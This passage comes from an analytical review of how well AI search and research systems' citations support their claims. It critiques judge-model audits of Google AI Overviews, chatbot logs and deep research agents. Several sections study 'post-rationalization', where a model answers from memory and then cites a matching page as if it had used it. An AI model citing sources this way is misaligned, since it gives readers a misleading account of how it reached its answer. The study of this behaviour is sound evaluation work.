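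GPT-4o's labels were again more lenient than the human ones. In the from-scratch group, GPT-4o labeled 18% of pairs as having no support, while people labeled 35% that way. If partial support counts as half, as in the TREC scores, average support in this group is 64% by GPT-4o's labels and 53% by the human ones. The two sets of labels still produced similar rankings of the competing systems, with a rank correlation above 0.79. An automatic judge of this kind is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how many of a system's citations are good.

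The human labels are also open to doubt. In a study of the disagreements, an independent person reassessed 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the first human judge (0.07). Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. But 0.27 is still low, so the result is better evidence that the task is hard for both people and models.

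The CiteEval study raises a more basic objection, that support is only part of what makes a citation good. A science-fiction script may support a statement about inertia, but a physics textbook would be a better source. Some sentences need no source, such as a calculation from figures already given in the answer. The researchers had people rate each statement's citations from 1 to 5, with all the retrieved passages in view, and compared these ratings with automatic scores. ALCE-style recall correlated with the ratings at 0.409 for single statements and 0.223 for whole answers. CiteEval's own metric, which uses GPT-4o, reached 0.731 and 0.668.

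The weak correlations don't show that ALCE measures support badly, because the raters also considered redundancy and credibility. The age of the judge model matters too, since another support-based recall measure, with GPT-4o as the judge, reached correlations of 0.607 and 0.526.

### A supporting source may not be the origin

Even a perfect check of whether a page supports a statement would not show whether the model got the statement from that page. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this and cite any retrieved page that supports it. The citation is correct, and the output looks the same as if the model had used the page.

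Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited page was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. They use the term "post-rationalization" for when the model instead answers from memory and then looks for a page that fits.

This may not matter to a reader who only wants to check a fact, since a supporting page allows that wherever the statement came from. It matters more if the reader takes the citations as a sign that the system weighed the evidence. A system that chooses its answer first and then searches for pages that agree can find one that supports a minority view and cite it accurately.

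Some systems are designed to add or change citations after the text is written. Of the methods using external sources that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 18% find their evidence after generating the text. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a checker that repairs citations. In one case, a sentence about attacks that reveal leaks of sensitive information cited a passage that didn't support it. The checker changed the citation to a passage that did and left the sentence as it was. This made the sentence verifiable, but the check didn't establish which passage, if any, the model had used.

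To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, which Cohere had trained to give cited answers. They took short cited phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added each phrase to the end of another document, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if that document had been chosen at random, 57% if the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

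The paper's abstract overstates this result by describing it as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The figure is the share of planted phrases that led to a citation, and the experiment did not measure how many ordinary citations were unfaithful. It does show that a matching phrase in a document on the right topic is often enough to produce a citation. Cohere's procedure may encourage this, because the model writes an answer without citations before writing a version with them. The experiment also depends on the assumption that the added phrase did not change how the model arrived at its answer.

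van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation. Changing the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The values at the answer itself had less influence. So the decision to cite seems to depend heavily on whether the same name appears in the question and the document.

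They also amplified the parts of the network involved in citing. This restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers, which suggests that answering and citing are partly separate. But they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not show that it ignored the document. Llama-3.1-8B is also small and bad at citing, and larger models may work differently. On harder questions with several documents, it cited exactly the right ones in only 0.1% of cases before the intervention.

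Researchers without access to a model's internal values can test whether a source influenced an answer by removing it. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes one retrieved document at a time and checks whether the answer or its citations change. It reports this separately from whether the citations match the expected documents. A change is evidence that the removed document had an influence. If nothing changes, the model may still have used the document and then, once it was gone, found the same fact in another document or in its memory.

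## Audits of deployed products in 2025 and 2026

Most audits of current products use an LLM judge instead of human annotators, and some check tens of thousands of claims. The largest audits concern AI Overviews, which Google says reach more than 2 billion people. Two of them, both from early 2026, seem to contradict each other. In one, the cited sources failed to support 11% of the claims, and in the other about 33%. The newest data in the audits below are from mid-September 2026.

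### Two audits of AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got an overview for 7,583. A language model split each overview into single claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages. The pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, and they contradicted or disagreed about another 4.1%. For example, one overview said the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page said it would not go into lunar orbit.

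*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the other audit, which the AI company Oumi carried out for *The New York Times*. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. In February 2026, when AI Overviews ran on Google's Gemini 3, 91% of the overviews contained the right answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

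| | Xu and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Trending searches | SimpleQA questions |
| Overviews checked for support | 7,491 | 1,609 |
| Claims checked | 98,020 | 4,876 |
| Claims per overview | About 13 | About 3 |
| Text given to the judge | Full text of the cited pages | Highlighted fragments of the cited pages |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi++, Oumi's own model |
| Claims supported | 89% | 67% |
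| Overviews fully supported | 42% | 39% (and correct) |

Differences between the queries explain part of the gap. SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong during screening, according to *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* in The Decoder. These obscure facts may appear on few pages. About half of the trending searches were about sports, and many pages report recent results.

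The two audits also checked claims against different amounts of text. Google's citations often link to a highlighted passage within a page, and Oumi checked the overview against those passages only. If the supporting sentence was in the next paragraph, the claim counted as unsupported, although a reader who opened the page could have found it. Oumi wanted to use the text that Google presented as the source, but Webb acknowledges that Google's system may draw on other parts of the page. Xu and colleagues used whole pages and accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview, which is generous because the median overview cited eight pages.

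The audits probably also use the word "claim" differently. Xu and colleagues counted single facts, whereas Webb describes a check of "each sentence". If 11% of facts lack support, each sentence contains three facts, and errors are independent, about 30% of sentences will contain at least one unsupported fact. That is close to Oumi's 33%, so the unit of counting could account for much of the gap.

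Human checks of the judges used small samples. Oumi checked HallOumi++ on 25 correct overviews and found an error rate of about 3%. Xu and colleagues had two annotators review 100 verdicts, but only 40 of these were for claims the judge had accepted. The annotators found that the judge had rated two of the 40 too favorably. If both were unsupported and the same error rate applied to all accepted claims, the unsupported share would rise from 11% to about 15%.

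Other problems may have made the 11% too high. The researchers could not read pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites. If those pages supported every disputed claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. The researchers also wrongly counted some weather claims as unsupported, because forecasts had changed by the time the crawler saved the page.

Neither audit varied one factor at a time, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap each factor explains. For everyday searches, 11% is the better estimate because it comes from queries people typed and the pages they would see. Oumi's figure applies to hard questions under a strict test.

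### Rates per claim and per answer

The two audits differ by a factor of three in unsupported claims but hardly at all in fully supported overviews. This is possible because long answers have more chances to fail. If a share *u* of claims is unsupported and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims is fully supported with probability

$$P(\text{fully supported}) = (1-u)^n$$

| Unsupported claims | Fully supported answers, 3 claims each | Fully supported answers, 13 claims each |
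|---|---|---|
| 11% | 70% | 22% |
| 33% | 30% | 0.5% |

Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of overviews were fully supported. If unsupported claims were spread randomly, the share would be about 22%, since 11% of claims were unsupported and overviews had about 13 claims each. Errors therefore cluster, with many overviews having none and a few having a lot. In 205 overviews, fewer than half the claims had support. Differences in length also raise the share of fully supported overviews somewhat, since short overviews are more often free of errors.

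One unsupported detail is enough to fail an overview, so a headline such as "half of AI Overviews are untrustworthy" is compatible with a low error rate per claim and is weak evidence of how serious the errors are.

Researchers confuse the two rates as well. In 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an audit of medical answers from several language models, in *Nature Communications*. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, summarizes the audit as finding that working links did not guarantee full support, even for models with retrieval. Xu and colleagues cite a range of 50% to 90% for statements without full support, but in SourceCheckup this range refers to whole answers. If 10% of statements are unsupported, independently of one another, about 65% of ten-statement answers will contain at least one unsupported statement.

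### Did support get worse with Gemini 3?

Oumi had run the same test in October 2025, when AI Overviews used Gemini 2. Correctness rose from 85% to 91% between the two rounds, but support from the cited sources appeared to fall. *The New York Times* emphasized this apparent decline, and The Decoder and Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reported that the share of correct answers without full support had risen from 37% to 56%.

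Oumi's own chart shows something slightly different. It covers only the 158 queries for which Oumi could reliably get an overview and its citations in both rounds, less than 4% of the 4,326 searches that the press articles mention. The 37% and 56% are also shares of all 158 overviews, not of the correct ones:

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
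| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The figures are 42% (37/89) and 60% (56/94) of the correct overviews. The press accounts used the wrong denominator but correctly reported that the second figure was higher.

The fall in support from 52% to 38% is probably not due to chance alone. Treating the two rounds as separate random samples gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 25 percentage points for the fall. The cause is less clear. If Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews, more of them would fail even at the same error rate per claim. If Google had started to highlight shorter passages, support would also appear to fall, because Oumi checked only the highlighted passages. The finding is a reason to repeat the test on more queries, but it doesn't establish that newer models cite less accurately.

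Google told the *Times* that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't reflect what people search for, and pointed to a smaller, fact-checked version of the dataset. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3 percentage points of each other. This answers the complaint about wrong reference answers, which affects only correctness, but not the complaint about unrepresentative questions, which is a good one and applies to both results.

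Oumi also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for building models such as HallOumi, and Webb's article advertises them. The results could still be correct, but outsiders could not rerun the check because HallOumi++ was not public when the article appeared.

Both audits predate Gemini 3.5, which Google launched in May 2026, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

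### Health questions in September 2026

The newest audit found much weaker support for cited statements. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, between September 16 and 18, 2026. They checked each cited statement against its cited pages using the public version of HallOumi, which classified 47.1% of 12,175 statements as supported.

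HallOumi turned out to be too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders accepted 67 and HallOumi only 54. The reported disagreements imply that HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 supported statements and 3 of the 33 unsupported ones. The true share *p* of supported statements can then be estimated from

$$\frac{51}{67}\,p + \frac{3}{33}\,(1-p) = 0.471$$

which gives *p* = 56.7%. Because the correction relies on only 100 statements, the 95% interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%. Agnoli and colleagues describe Oumi's audit as using the same classifier, but Oumi used the unreleased HallOumi++, so the correction can't be carried over to its 67%.

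A further 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. If these count as unsupported, as they did in the 2023 human audit, citation recall is only about 40%, even using the corrected figure and excluding statements whose pages could not be read.

In the trending-search audit, by contrast, health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. That figure comes from only 74 overviews, and the judge could look for support in every page the overview cited. The HealthBench questions were also much longer, averaging 44 words, although limiting the analysis to shorter ones did not change the main conclusions. The two results differ too much for either to serve as a general figure for health searches.

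Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Support had practically no correlation with accuracy and completeness (0.01). Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%. One possible explanation is that Gemini answers largely from memory and adds matching pages afterwards, but the audit could not test this because Google doesn't show which pages the model received.

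### What chatbots retrieve but don't cite

Chat logs contain some of this missing information. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The logs included the search results as well as the citations. The researchers also sent 1,000 prompts to models released between February and May 2026: GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash.

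Researchers split answers from generative search engines into claims and looked for support for each claim, first in the citations directly after it, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in search results that the answer didn't cite. The citations directly after the claim supported only 30–46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% had support only in uncited search results. At least 15–20% had no support in anything the system had retrieved.

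So a missing or unhelpful citation often doesn't mean the model made the claim up. The model may have found a suitable page and failed to cite it. In that case better search would not help, though the reader still can't check the claim from the answer. Grok was an extreme case in the donated conversations, citing an average of 0.7 pages per answer.

Claims without any support were also less likely to be true. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them and 3.33 for those supported only by uncited results. Amani and colleagues report 93% agreement between the judges and human annotators on support. However, each product had a different judge, from that product's developer, so comparisons between the four products are unreliable.

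The Tow Center for Digital Journalism's 2025 test measured whether AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts, not whether their citations supported their answers.

### Deep research agents

A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report, so it has more material but also more chances to cite the wrong page. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared such agents with ordinary search modes in August 2025. It tested nine systems on 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

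GPT-5 was the judge. The table shows the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported, and citation accuracy, which is the share of citations whose source supported the statement.

| System | Unsupported statements (%) | Citation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6 | 72.3 |
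| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 did far better in deep research mode than in search mode. The other deep research agents did worse than the ordinary search modes of You.com and Perplexity, where 23–47% of statements lacked support.

Some of these figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's reports averaged 30 statements, of which about seven were relevant to the question. If 97.5% of those seven had no support, the average report contained about 0.2 relevant statements with support. But it also contained about six citations, and three or four of them (58%) were accurate. Nearly all the accurate citations would have to be attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper also gives two different citation accuracies for Gemini, 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text.

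The judge's verdicts also correlated only 0.62 with human ones. About 15% of pages could not be opened, so a statement that relied on one of them counted as unsupported unless another source backed it. The difference between GPT-5's two modes is large enough that some error would not erase it, but the exact percentages and the ranking of the other agents deserve little weight.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested the effect of search depth more directly. They built research agents around 14 models and had an LLM judge compare each cited sentence with the page. For the commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were on the right topic, but only 39–77% of citations supported the facts in the sentence. The researchers then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, for two of the models:

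| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, citations supported (%) | Claude Opus 4.6, citations supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average fall is 42 percentage points (given as 42% in the paper). Onweller and colleagues attribute it to information overload, in which a model that has more pages to combine more easily attaches a fact to the wrong page. The pattern fits this explanation, but the scoring method could produce a similar pattern.

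The judge evaluated one citation at a time. If a sentence combined facts from two pages and cited both, each citation could fail even though the two pages together supported the sentence. The 2023 human audit gave credit for such citations. The program that extracted the citations also applied each one to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including any it was not meant to support. If deeper searches led to more combined sentences or longer uncited stretches, the score would fall even if the model made no new mistakes.

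Long pages may have caused further false failures. The judge of topical relevance received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. The paper doesn't mention such a limit for the judge of factual support, but its pseudocode passes the same page content to both. If the limit applied to both, a claim supported only near the end of a long page would have counted as unsupported. That would have lowered the scores at every depth. It could explain the decline only if deeper searches led the models to cite longer pages or details further down.

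The samples also seem to have been small. The paper lists 130 queries, but each model probably answered about 30, because the 14 models' success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth and some, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130 queries. The paper does not give the number of citations behind each row of the table, and GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two tool calls could be as few as 11 out of 14.

Support fell for both models, but by very different amounts. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between two and ten calls. A better test would give the judge full pages, score a sentence's citations together, and report how many citations the agent made at each depth.
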